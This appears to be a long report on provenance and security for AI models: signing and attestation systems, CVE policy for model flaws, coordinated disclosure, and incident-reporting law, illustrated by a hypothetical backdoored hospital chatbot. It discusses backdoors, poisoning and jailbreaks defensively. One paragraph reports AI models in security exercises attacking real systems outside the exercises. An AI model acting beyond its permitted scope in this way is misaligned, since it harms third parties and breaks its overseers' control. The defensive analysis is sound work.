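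Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids long-lived keys. *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the publisher or an automated training job proves its identity through OpenID Connect, the system behind many "sign in with" buttons. Sigstore then issues a certificate that links this identity to a temporary key and lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore's log preserves the certificate and signature, so people can still verify the model years later. The log can't stop a rogue employee from signing a model in a company's name, but it can reveal the signature if someone is watching.

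Downloaders have to specify whose signature they expect. IBM, for example, tells users of its Granite models to check for the identity `Granite.Preview@ibm.com`. Without that check, a malicious model signed under the attacker's own name would pass. The hospital should also get the expected identity from somewhere other than the model's page, because someone who has taken over an abandoned account can change the verification instructions there.

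Google (2025) recommends checking a model's signature when someone uploads it to a hub, when a company chooses it for a product, and when a developer uses it to train another model. A fine-tuner who skips the last check could build on a tampered model and then sign the result in good faith.

### Who signs models

A few large companies sign their models. NVIDIA reports in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* that since March 2025 it has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. These include Llama 3.1, which Meta developed. Users check the signature with NVIDIA's certificate, so it shows that NVIDIA published this copy, but not that the weights came from Meta. IBM signs its Granite models but still calls signing an "experimental feature".

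Hugging Face lets uploaders sign each commit, or change, they make to a repository. Its *Signing commits with GPG* points out that anyone can put someone else's name on an unsigned commit. Schorlemmer and colleagues found that of 2.02 million commits in 2023, about 1,240 were signed and only 296, or roughly one in 7,000, had valid signatures. A signature also covers only one commit, and the commits before and after it may be unsigned.

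That count is three years old, and there doesn't seem to be a comparable one for 2026. Since June 2026, automated systems have been able to publish to Hugging Face with a short-lived proof of identity instead of a stored password-like token, according to Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026). This makes it harder to steal a publisher's access, but it doesn't give the downloader a signature to check. PyPI, the main site for Python packages, has a similar system and warns that it doesn't prove that the code is safe, that its authors are trustworthy, or that nobody altered the package before or after the build.

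Signing rates seem to depend mostly on whether the hub requires signatures. Maven Central does, and 97.1% of its files had them in 2023. At the other three hubs that Schorlemmer and colleagues studied, the rate was 1% or less. Well-publicised attacks such as SolarWinds had no visible effect on signing rates.

A hub could also sign models for its users. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which users uploaded models to Google's Kaggle as usual, and Kaggle signed each one with the identity of the uploader's account. This would probably raise signing rates more than advice would. But protection begins only at upload, so the hub would also sign a model that someone had tampered with on the developer's machines. Hubs that adopt this approach should never reuse account names, or should sign with a permanent account number. Otherwise, someone who took over an abandoned name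 could get valid signatures under it.

### Recording each step

A signature on the finished model doesn't reveal how anyone made it. in-toto, a framework from software security, records each step separately. Whoever carries out a step signs a file, called a link, that lists the hashes of everything that went in and came out. A separate plan sets out which steps should happen, in what order, and who may sign for each. The hospital's chatbot might have these links:

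| Step | Inputs | Output | Signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | base-8b, dosing-notes-v3 | ward-chat-8b | Research group |
| Quantisation | ward-chat-8b | 4-bit copy | Volunteer |
| Packaging | 4-bit copy, system prompt | Chatbot | Application builder |

Each output has the same hash when it appears as the next step's input, so a program can follow the chain from the chatbot back to base-8b. If the volunteer signs nothing, the chain breaks, because the research group's signature doesn't cover the compressed copy. But if the conversion software always gives the same output for the same input, anyone can check the volunteer's claim by repeating the quantisation and comparing hashes. Repeating a long training run to check a developer's claim would cost far too much.

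The OpenSSF tool already stores its list of files as an in-toto statement, according to PyPI's *Model Signing*, so developers could add training records without inventing a new format. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) proposes starting with signatures and progressing to tamper-proof records of this kind. Maruseac and colleagues hope to add details such as training data sources and hardware.

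### Letting a platform watch the training

A developer that writes its own attestation can lie in it. *AIBoMGen*, from Ghent University, addresses this by having a separate platform run the training. The developer submits a dataset, a model and settings, but can't run its own code. The platform trains the model in an isolated container and hashes the inputs and outputs. It then writes an in-toto link and an AIBOM, and signs both. Anyone can later submit a file to the platform to check whether its hash matches the one recorded in the link.

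Producing the record took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds on average. This added about 3% to the shortest training runs, which lasted 13 seconds, and under 0.2% to the longest, which lasted nearly four minutes. These were tiny jobs on one computer, and the timing test varied only how long training ran, so it doesn't show how the overhead grows with file size. Still, the added time should stay small relative to training. Hashing a 140-gigabyte model at 500 megabytes a second would take under five minutes, compared with weeks of training.

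A model file can contain malicious code that runs when someone opens it, so the platform loads models in a restricted mode inside a container. If someone alters the results afterwards, the hashes no longer match. The platform can't protect against an attacker who breaks out of the container or steals the single key that signs everything. It also doesn't check whether data is harmful, so a poisoned dataset in the right format passes.

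The AIBoMGen prototype only trains models to classify or predict from images and tables, so it couldn't produce the hospital's chatbot. It also doesn't yet link a model's record to its parent's. The researchers suggest that a consumer protection agency could back a public version. That might suit small developers, but a leading AI company is unlikely to train its models on an outside platform. If it ran the platform itself, customers would again have to trust the company.

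### TAIBOM and Atlas

*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues) describes a record that covers more of a model's life. The people responsible for each dataset, piece of code, settings file and set of weights sign it, and the record links these components. If someone discovers a vulnerability in a training library, a program can follow the links to every model trained with that library.

The paper also presents TAIBOM as a way to detect data poisoning, which overstates what hashes can do. Hashes reveal changes made after someone signed the dataset, but not poisoned documents already in it. For very large datasets, Safronov and colleagues suggest signing only a sample, which would weaken even the protection against later changes. If the sample covers 1% of the data blocks and an attacker alters one block, the check will miss it 99% of the time.

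Atlas, a system from Intel Labs, relies on hardware instead of the signer's honesty. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that prevents even the computer's owner from reading or changing what runs inside. The processor can also sign a measurement of the software it has loaded. These protections help when a developer rents computers from a cloud company that might tamper with the training or skip steps to save money.

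*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system that hashes everything entering and leaving each stage and signs the result with a key from the protected environment. Each attestation includes the hashes of the attestations for its inputs, so nobody can replace an earlier one unnoticed. A public log stores all the attestations. In preliminary tests of fine-tuning small language models, the system increased training time by less than 8%.

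Those tests leave out the main difficulty with large models, which train on thousands of graphics processors (GPUs). Atlas protects data on its way to a GPU, but support for attesting to the GPU itself was limited. Spoczynski and colleagues expect newer hardware to help. They also exclude physical attacks and side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from clues such as timing. *AIBoMGen* avoids hardware-protected environments partly because Intel's have a history of side-channel vulnerabilities.

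| System | Basis for trusting the record | Measured cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIBoMGen | A separate platform runs the training | 0.35–0.39 seconds per run | Allows only a few kinds of training |
| TAIBOM | Each party signs its own part | Not reported | Signers can make false statements |
| Atlas | Hardware measures the software that ran | Under 8% more training time | GPUs, and attacks on the hardware |

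The best choice depends on who might lie. Atlas suits a developer that distrusts its cloud provider, while a platform like AIBoMGen is better for a customer that distrusts the developer. TAIBOM is enough when everyone is honest but someone may have made a mistake, which is probably the most common case.

### Poisoned models, earlier data and closed models

If a developer unknowingly trains a model on 250 poisoned documents and then signs the model, the signature is still valid. It shows who signed the model and that nobody has changed it since, so an investigator can rule out tampering after release and knows whom to contact. But the signature will remain valid even after someone finds the backdoor those documents created, so verification tools also need a list of withdrawn models. Safronov and colleagues leave the question of how to revoke an attestation to future work.

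An attestation also can't verify anything that happened before recording began. A link for the hospital's model can prove that dosing-notes-v3 went into the training, but not that two pharmacists checked the doses. If the developer of base-8b kept no signed records, the chain ends at that model, however careful everyone was afterwards. Nobody can go back and observe a finished training run, so the most its developer can do is sign whatever logs it kept.

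Many of the most capable models are closed, so customers have no signature to check. A provider could run its model on trusted hardware that attests to the hash of the loaded weights. If the provider had published the hash of each version, customers could then detect an unannounced switch to another model, such as the smaller, cheaper substitutes that Spoczynski and colleagues mention as a risk. But customers can't tell from a hash what the model was trained on, so they have to rely on the provider's own account or on an outside assessor with access to its training records.

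## Deciding what counts as a flaw in a model and reporting it

Suppose a researcher finds a backdoor in base-8b, the open-weight model that the hospital's chatbot is derived from. When a message contains a certain string of nonsense characters, the model prints everything in its input, including the application builder's hidden instructions and any patient notes the chatbot has looked up. A software library with such a backdoor would get a CVE identifier, and scanners would soon check for it. People who handle vulnerabilities disagree about whether a model should get an identifier too.

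### The case against CVE identifiers for models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a weights file is only a set of numbers. Other software loads it, controls who may send it requests and acts on the answers, and engineers can patch that software. Many faults blamed on models do lie outside the weights. Some file formats for weights, for example, can carry malicious code. Converting the model to a safer format removes the danger without changing its weights, so any CVE identifier should go to the software that loads the file.

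NVIDIA compares attacks on models to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. The database is working as designed, and the fault lies with the website, which passed on the text without checking it. By this analogy, a jailbroken model is only doing what its training makes it do, and the application should have blocked the request or limited the damage.

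The comparison between jailbreaks and SQL injection is weaker than it looks. Databases offer a dependable way to separate commands from data, so a competent web programmer can prevent SQL injection completely, but no filter yet stops every jailbreak. Limiting what the model can access is good advice, but it doesn't let an application builder control what the model outputs.

Before giving a model a vulnerability identifier, NVIDIA would ask whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security guarantee, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model for an identifier to help users find and fix it. A jailbreak in one language model would fail the second test because all language models can be jailbroken. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for weights that someone has deliberately poisoned to create a reproducible backdoor, but it thinks checking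 where data and models came from is often a better answer even then.

The policy OpenAI (2025) published on 20 November is similar. As a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), OpenAI assigns CVE identifiers for its own products. It excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with a model's behaviour or output, and directs people to report them through other channels. It generally does not assign identifiers for faults on its own servers, only for important, exploitable faults in software it distributes.

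Leaving out server faults makes sense for ordinary software, because customers have no fix to install, but it makes less sense for models. If OpenAI fixed a hosted model that had picked up a bad trait, any student model already distilled from it could still have the trait, and the student's developer would have no public record of the problem.

A CNA's refusal isn't always final. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* describe a case in which one CNA did not consider an issue a vulnerability, but a second did and published the record. The minutes don't show that the case involved AI, but a researcher reporting a backdoored model could also try a second CNA.

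### The case for tracking them

*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) calls for a global database of AI vulnerabilities. It argues that CVE and related databases were designed for static faults in code, so they leave out faults that come from training data or a model's behaviour. CISA had suggested that AI engineers track vulnerabilities in models with something like CVE. StackAware's podcast episode *How should we track AI vulnerabilities?* called this a bad recommendation, because CVE already produces too many alerts and AI systems don't behave the same way every time.

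The second objection doesn't apply to the backdoor in base-8b, which works whenever the string appears. The first objection has since become more serious, because the number of new CVE records has grown sharply and NIST no longer tries to analyse every one.

*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes separate identifiers for safety hazards in AI. Ideally, a central committee would issue them, but until one exists, each developer could number the hazards in its own systems. The paper acknowledges that this could cause overlapping numbers and confusion. A worse problem is that a developer won't number something it doesn't regard as a hazard, which leaves the people outside the company, who most need the identifier, without one.

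### The CVE programme's guidance

When the CVE programme's AI working group asked members which cases deserved an identifier, the results were "surprisingly mixed" (CVE Program, 2025). The group published guidance on AI-related vulnerabilities on 18 February 2025, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025).

In *No CVE, no problem?*, a blog post from a security company, Keller summarises the group's early thinking about prompt injection, in which an attacker gets a model to follow instructions planted in the text it reads. An attack that only gets past a filter generally doesn't qualify, but one that leads to a classic security weakness, such as hidden functionality or the exposure of personal data, can. The result therefore matters more than whether the cause lies in code or in weights. The backdoor in base-8b is hidden functionality and exposes patients' notes.

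By October 2025, the group had drafted a playbook for companies that release AI products. The group told the CVE Program's board that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves, which is closer to NVIDIA's view. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) appears to support this. Maugeri used a team of AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 and found that about 2,000 (1.57%) concerned AI. Two-thirds of those were traditional vulnerabilities in AI software, and the rest involved attacks on AI itself, such as poisoning. But these figures can't settle the dispute, because the CVE Program rejects most model flaws, so its AI records would mostly concern software flaws anyway.

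### Types of weakness and the AVID database

CVE identifies individual vulnerabilities. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which MITRE also runs, describes the general types of mistake behind them. Its AI category, MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, had four entries in April 2026:

- failing to handle inputs that someone has subtly altered to fool a recognition system
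- failing to check a generative model's output
- failing to neutralise malicious text before it reaches a language model
- choosing unsafe settings for running a model

None of the four entries describes a model that learned a backdoor in training. The second, third and fourth mostly describe mistakes by whoever builds or runs the application. MITRE acknowledges that it is still hard to separate attacks on AI from the weaknesses that make them possible, but argues that most weaknesses come down to insecure behaviour, whether the cause is code, configuration or data. A backdoored model could therefore fall under CWE's general entries.

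The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by the non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, accepts a much wider range of problems. Longpre and colleagues describe its three categories as security, ethics and performance, so it could include both a backdoor and a tendency to recommend dangerous doses. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted only 40 public vulnerability entries in AVID, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023. AVID also publishes less formal reports, and many of those numbered in 2026 repeat CVE records for ordinary bugs in AI software, such as one in an image-generation program that lets an attacker delete files (AVID).

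### How each approach would treat the backdoor

The table compares the backdoor in base-8b with a second fault, a tendency to give dangerous doses without any trigger or attacker. Some entries are interpretations, because none of the rules mentions exactly these cases.

| Approach | Backdoor that leaks patient notes | Dangerous doses without a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Possibly a CVE identifier, if someone planted it deliberately | No identifier; the application should check the answers |
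| OpenAI's policy, if base-8b were its model | Unclear: weights are something it distributes, but the fault is model behaviour | Excluded |
| CVE working group's early position | Probably qualifies | Probably doesn't |
| CWE's AI category | No matching entry | Covers an application that fails to check the output |
| AVID | Could be listed | Could be listed |
| Hazard numbers from developers | Only if the developer agrees | Only if the developer agrees |

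The backdoor should get a CVE identifier because it is in a particular file, anyone can reproduce it, and users can respond by blocking the string or changing models. With an identifier, a scanner could match the advisory to every AIBOM that lists base-8b as a component or parent.

NVIDIA's second test is a sensible way to limit the number of identifiers, but it shouldn't require the poisoning to be deliberate. Investigators usually can't tell from the weights whether a backdoor was planted or learned by accident, and users need the same warning either way.

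A vulnerability identifier for a backdoor in base-8b wouldn't show which fine-tuned models are affected, because later training sometimes removes the backdoor. Each fine-tuner could report this with the VEX statuses used for ordinary software, starting with "under investigation" and moving to "affected" or "not affected" after testing the trigger. A quantised copy keeps nearly all of the original model's behaviour, so it should count as affected until someone shows otherwise.

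The dosing fault doesn't fit CVE's definition of a vulnerability, and widening the definition would bring in a huge number of ordinary errors. But if one revision of base-8b gets a common drug wrong far more often than the previous one, users could act on that knowledge. A separate list such as AVID would be a better place to report it, provided the entries use the same model identifiers as AIBOMs so that software can search both.

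### What AI companies accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) is the largest study of what companies do with such reports. Piao, Li and Woods looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors from the product lists of the research company Gartner. They found a reporting channel at 64% of the vendors, though 21 companies provided little more than an email address. About 40% of all vendors offered rewards. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities, and some of those did so to exclude them.

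Companies that make models did best. Nearly half mentioned AI vulnerabilities, and only 8% had no reporting channel. Companies selling data science and machine learning platforms did worst, with 68% having no channel. Many fine-tuners work on these platforms, so a fault in one could affect many models.

Piao and colleagues counted how often the policies accepted or excluded each type of problem.

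| Problem | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, and companies most often stated no position. Data poisoning came up only seven times, so someone who found the backdoor in base-8b would usually have to guess whether its developer wanted to know. The dosing error would count as a hallucination or harmful output, and many companies don't accept reports of those.

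Eight of the companies excluded problems for lack of evidence of a security impact, seven because they regarded the behaviour as expected, and five because nobody could reproduce it reliably. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. This is a fair reason not to pay a bounty for every jailbreak, but it doesn't justify ignoring them, because a prompt that works in one person's session will work in anyone's.

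Companies may still accept reports of problems that their bounty programmes exclude. Google has a separate channel for reporting abuse, and some other companies also direct reports about model behaviour elsewhere. But researchers then have to find the right channel, and it may not offer the same response times or legal protection as the bounty programme.

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving the vendors. Most of the incidents concerned unsafe content, while the policies focused on technical attacks. Companies are therefore more open to reports about faults that threaten their own systems and intellectual property than to reports about unsafe content.

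At least 20 companies made AI-related changes to their policies in 2024, and more than 15 did in the first eight months of 2025, so the 18% figure has probably risen.

### Legal protection for people who test models

Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour clause in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that didn't. This is encouraging, but a promise to protect research that follows a policy may not cover tests for anything the policy excludes. For example, researchers who look for jailbreaks may lack legal protection if the policy puts jailbreaks out of scope.

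Testing a model creates risks that testing ordinary software usually doesn't. To find out whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon, a researcher has to ask it, which may break the terms of use and get their account closed. The Justice Department's policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research offers little help if a company closes their account. The policy also may not cover research into bias or bad medical advice, which isn't security research in the usual sense.

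Open-weight models avoid part of this problem because a researcher can run a model such as base-8b on a private computer, with no account to lose and no company watching the prompts. Researchers who study closed models therefore need the stronger promise, which covers both safety and security research and rules out account bans and lawsuits.

### Proposals for coordinated flaw disclosure

In 2024, Cattell and colleagues proposed extending coordinated disclosure from vulnerabilities to all kinds of flaws. Because a model's flaws are matters of degree, they wanted developers to state what each model is for, and anyone reporting a flaw to supply statistical evidence that the model falls short of that purpose. An independent panel would settle disagreements.

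Hundreds of people tried this procedure at the DEF CON security conference that August. Longpre and colleagues report that participants received a detailed model card stating the model's intended use and scope, submitted reports through a dedicated platform, and could take disputes to the panel. The test showed that the procedure can work when someone has written a clear scope and assembled a panel in advance, but most models on Hugging Face have neither.

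Longpre and 33 co-authors broadened the proposal in March 2025. Their summary, Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), recommends that researchers submit reports in a standard form and follow agreed rules of good faith. It also recommends that companies protect researchers who do so and pay bounties for flaws, and that a new Disclosure Coordination Center pass each report to everyone the flaw affects.

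The center would do for AI flaws roughly what CERT/CC does for software vulnerabilities. It would address the biggest gap, since a company that learns of a jailbreak has no commercial reason to warn competitors whose models share the weakness. The proposal leaves open the difficult question of who would pay for the center and who would trust it with a collection of unfixed flaws.

### FLARE-AI

The same community later built a reporting tool, FLARE-AI, and released it on 1 July 2026. Longpre and colleagues began by comparing 12 existing reporting systems from AI companies, security agencies and incident databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and some of these experts used early versions of the tool to report real flaws they had found.

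The 12 existing systems had little in common. MITRE's form for attacks on AI has 53 fields, while OpenAI's bug bounty form has seven. Only three systems let people report anonymously. AI companies told the team that they need to know which model and version someone used, where they were, and whether they reached it through a website, an API or another company's product, but most forms asked only for the model's name. Only two asked whether the flaw was already public, which largely determines how urgent the flaw is.

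Reporting a flaw through FLARE-AI takes eight steps. In the first, the reporter states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which later questions appear. In the second step, the reporter gives contact details and identifies the affected system. Later steps cover topics such as the harm, the evidence and the reporter's plans for publication.

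Every report has six core items: the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kind of impact, the time and an identifier for the reporter. Reporters with more information can fill in up to 30 fields. This is a reasonable compromise between researchers, who wanted a short form, and companies, which wanted more detail.

In the last step, FLARE-AI produces a machine-readable file and suggests recipients based on the model named in the report. These can include several developers, security agencies and public databases. The reporter chooses among them or downloads the file and sends it privately. By default, the tool doesn't keep a copy, so there is no central store of unfixed flaws for attackers to steal.

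*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes the public version at launch as a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. For the others, it produced a list of suggested recipients and a file for the reporter to send them.

FLARE-AI can send reports to VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for coordinating disclosure, and this may turn out to be the most important of its working connections. CERT/CC specialists will review the reports and, where warranted, contact affected companies and issue CVE identifiers, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. This gives FLARE-AI some of the functions of the proposed coordination centre without a new organisation. But CERT/CC was built for security vulnerabilities, so it may have less to offer someone reporting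 that a model recommends dangerous doses.

### Reporting a flaw in a fine-tune

Suppose a hospital pharmacist discovers the backdoor while using the chatbot and reports ward-chat-8b, the research group's fine-tune, through FLARE-AI. The developer of base-8b would not automatically be notified, because the tool selects recipients based on the model the reporter names. Longpre and colleagues leave flaws that spread through fine-tuning or shared training data to future work. The report would reach base-8b's developer only if the pharmacist knew about base-8b and added its developer as a recipient, or if a specialist at CERT/CC linked the flaw to base-8b.

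The pharmacist may not even know the name ward-chat-8b, because the product has its own name and the research group's model is two steps upstream of it. FLARE-AI lets people mark the model as unknown, which is better than making them guess, but then the tool has no model name to match.

The missing link would be fairly easy to add. When a reporter names a model, the tool could look up the model's declared parent on Hugging Face, whose staff helped design FLARE-AI, and ask the reporter to try the same prompts on it. If the reporter can't run the test, the fine-tuner could. If the parent shows the same fault, the report should go to both developers.

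Sending every report upstream without this check would be a mistake. A popular base model has thousands of descendants, and its developer would struggle to find the few reports that mattered among complaints about faults that other people's fine-tuning had created.

Warnings also have to reach people downstream. If the first report concerns base-8b, the research group needs to know. Hugging Face could put a notice on the page of every model that declares base-8b as its parent and email the uploaders. These warnings would miss models with no declared parent, and might miss the volunteer's compressed copy if its page is out of date, but they would still reach far more people than the researcher could.

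### Keeping a flaw secret when there is no patch

An embargo still works fairly well when the developer hosts the model, because they can use the time to add a filter or go back to an earlier version. With open weights, no fix will reach the copies people already have.

OpenAI's policy asks researchers to keep a vulnerability secret until the company has "a solution or sufficient mitigation", and sets no deadline. The policy doesn't cover model behaviour, but if the same rule were applied to an open-weight model with a fault that the developer couldn't remove, researchers might have to keep the fault secret forever. Users would keep choosing the model without knowing about it.

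An embargo on an open-weight model should therefore have a fixed time limit, such as the 45 days CERT/CC allows for software, but serve a different purpose from a software embargo. The developer can use the time to test its other models, contact the largest downstream users and prepare a replacement. Fine-tuners can check whether their own models still respond to the trigger.

How much to publish afterwards depends on the flaw. The trigger for the backdoor in base-8b is a fixed string, which any application can block with a few lines of code. Whoever planted the backdoor already knows the trigger, so keeping it secret mainly harms defenders. A jailbreak that works on many models is harder to block, because attackers can reword it to get around a simple filter. For such a jailbreak, it is better to publish the list of affected models and how often the attack works, and give the prompt only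 to developers and trusted testers.

### Rating a fault that appears only sometimes

The usual severity score, CVSS, lets an analyst mark an attack as difficult but has no field for how often it works, such as 3% of the time. For many model flaws, that success rate is the most important fact. Piao and colleagues report that Google has adapted by assessing impact and probability separately, and Microsoft by using its own severity table for AI.

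A low rate can still be serious. If an attack succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts, and a program can make 100 attempts in minutes. When a fault involves no attacker, the number of users matters more. A dangerous answer in one of every 10,000 conversations would occur 100 times a day in a product with a million daily conversations.

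Researchers and developers also disagree about whether a flaw exists when a model fails only some of the time. Suppose a researcher runs a prompt 1,000 times and gets 12 dangerous answers, a rate of 1.2%. If the developer runs it 100 times, it has about a 30% chance of seeing no dangerous answers, and may then conclude that the flaw can't be reproduced. A report should therefore give the number of failures and trials, along with the exact model version, system prompt and sampling settings. With 12 failures in 1,000 trials, the true rate is probably between about 0.7% and 2.1%, and the developer can use that range to decide how many trials to run.

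FLARE-AI has separate ratings for harm to an individual and harm to society. Academic researchers had pointed out that flattery or slightly wrong information may do little damage to one person but a lot when millions of people receive it. Separate ratings are better than a single score, though reporters can rarely know how many people use a model. The developer of an open-weight model can't know either, and the severity of a flaw may differ between products that use the model. A wrong dose matters far more in a hospital than in a general chatbot, so a rating for base-8b should describe the fault and leave each deployer to judge the consequences.

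### Reports that could spread harm

Some evidence is dangerous or illegal to send. If an image generator produces child sexual abuse material, the person who discovers this may commit a crime by keeping the image or emailing it to companies. Of the 12 systems in the survey, only the AI Incident Database gave reporters guidance on this.

FLARE-AI screens for child sexual abuse material at the start of a report. If the reporter says it is involved, the tool blocks the report and directs them to the proper authorities. This prevents the tool from distributing illegal images, but the developer and downstream companies don't get a warning through it. Child-safety organisations consulted on the design recommended a second track. The evidence would go to a body such as the Internet Watch Foundation, while a separate report containing only fixed fields would name the model and the type of fault.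 That would be safer for the reporter than sending evidence to companies, and more useful to everyone running the model than no warning.

A similar split would suit reports of models that give instructions for making weapons. Most recipients need to know which model gave the instructions, how reliably it does so, and whether models derived from it do the same. Only the few people who have to reproduce the fault need the prompt and the answer. FLARE-AI's design already gives developers the full technical details and gives public databases only the information meant for publication. Reporters still need to be careful with free text, because a description of how an attack works can be enough for someone to repeat it.

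## Reporting and sharing AI incidents

People who report a flaw can usually demonstrate it to others. A hospital whose chatbot has recommended ten times the right dose may not know the cause or be able to reproduce the error. It can still record what happened in an incident report, which becomes more useful when it can be compared with other reports.

Suppose five hospitals report in the same year that their chatbots recommended dangerous doses. The chatbots come from five vendors and have different names, so the cases look unrelated. But if the reports name the underlying model, investigators might notice that three of the chatbots run ward-chat-8b. If only 2% of hospital chatbots use that model, the chance that three or more of the five would use it by coincidence is about one in 13,000. Investigators would still have to test the model, but they would know which one to test. To calculate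 those odds, they would need to know the 2% figure, and no public register records which products run which models.

In 2026, four of Anthropic's AI models, each in a separate security exercise, broke into or attacked real computer systems unrelated to the exercises. Anthropic found that the same outside partner had built all four exercises. In each one, the model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The repeated mistake suggests a problem with how the partner built its tests, whereas a single case might have looked like an isolated slip.

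Aviation learned the value of sharing incidents from a fatal crash. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood an ambiguous clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Since 1976, American pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts remove the names, look for patterns, alert whoever can fix the problem and publish the reports. The aviation regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes.

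### What the law requires

| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | How fast | Who else may see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | "Critical safety incidents" | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a public safety authority, if someone is in imminent danger | Exempt from public-records requests; anonymised annual summaries from 2027 |
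| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Much the same incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | The office will publish annual reports |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | The system's provider | Serious incidents | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The European Commission; no public list |
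| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk, since August 2025 | The model's provider | Serious incidents | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code of practice | Authorities, under confidentiality rules |

In July 2026, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It did not postpone the duty on the largest general-purpose models. The Cyber Resilience Act separately requires 24-hour warnings about product security.

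California's definition is narrow and excludes, for example, a chatbot that tells one patient to take a dangerous dose of a drug. It covers stolen or altered model weights and loss of control of a model, but only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk.

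The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader and includes death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. For AI medical devices, the AI Act leaves the reporting of most harm to health to the medical-device rules, which already require manufacturers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days.

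The laws also differ in how much they would help with tracing. A report under California's law must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model, but it doesn't have to give the model's version or parent. A report under the EU's code of practice should give the model involved, the chain of events and an analysis of the root cause, which is much closer to what an investigator needs.

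All these duties fall on the two ends of the supply chain. In the hospital example, the base model's developer and the company that sells the chatbot might have to report, but the research group that fine-tuned the model and the volunteer who compressed it would not. None of the laws requires the authority that receives a report to warn other companies whose products contain the same model.

### Voluntary channels

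The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, is the best-known public collection of AI incident reports. Anyone can submit an incident, and editors group the reports that concern the same event. Most entries are based on news stories, so the database shows which harms attract journalists better than it shows how often each harm occurs. Journalists also rarely know which model a product runs, let alone which revision.

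In February 2025, the OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents so that countries and databases could compare their records. Seven of its 29 criteria are mandatory, and these cover basics such as what happened, when, and how severe the harm was. Sections on the model and its data are optional, and a reporter who doesn't know the answers will leave them blank.

In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. One developer could warn another of a shared weakness within days, but the agreement doesn't cover hospitals, fine-tuners or most application builders.

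The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI security threats with operators of critical infrastructure. Similar centres already serve banks, hospitals and other industries. The plan concerns security threats, so a dosing error with no attacker may be outside the center's scope, as it is outside Gold Eagle's.

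| Channel | Model version | Base model | Dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | No separate field | No separate field | No separate field |
| OECD framework | Optional, with other details of the system | No separate criterion | Optional section on data |
| Frontier Model Forum | Form not public | Form not public | Form not public |
| Planned US centre | No form yet | No form yet | No form yet |

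The public records are therefore much easier to search for incidents involving a particular company than for incidents involving descendants of base-8b. An optional field for a model identifier, in the same format that AIBOMs use, would fix much of this problem. Reporters who know only the product's name could leave the field empty, and the vendor could fill it in later.

### The Mythos 5 incident

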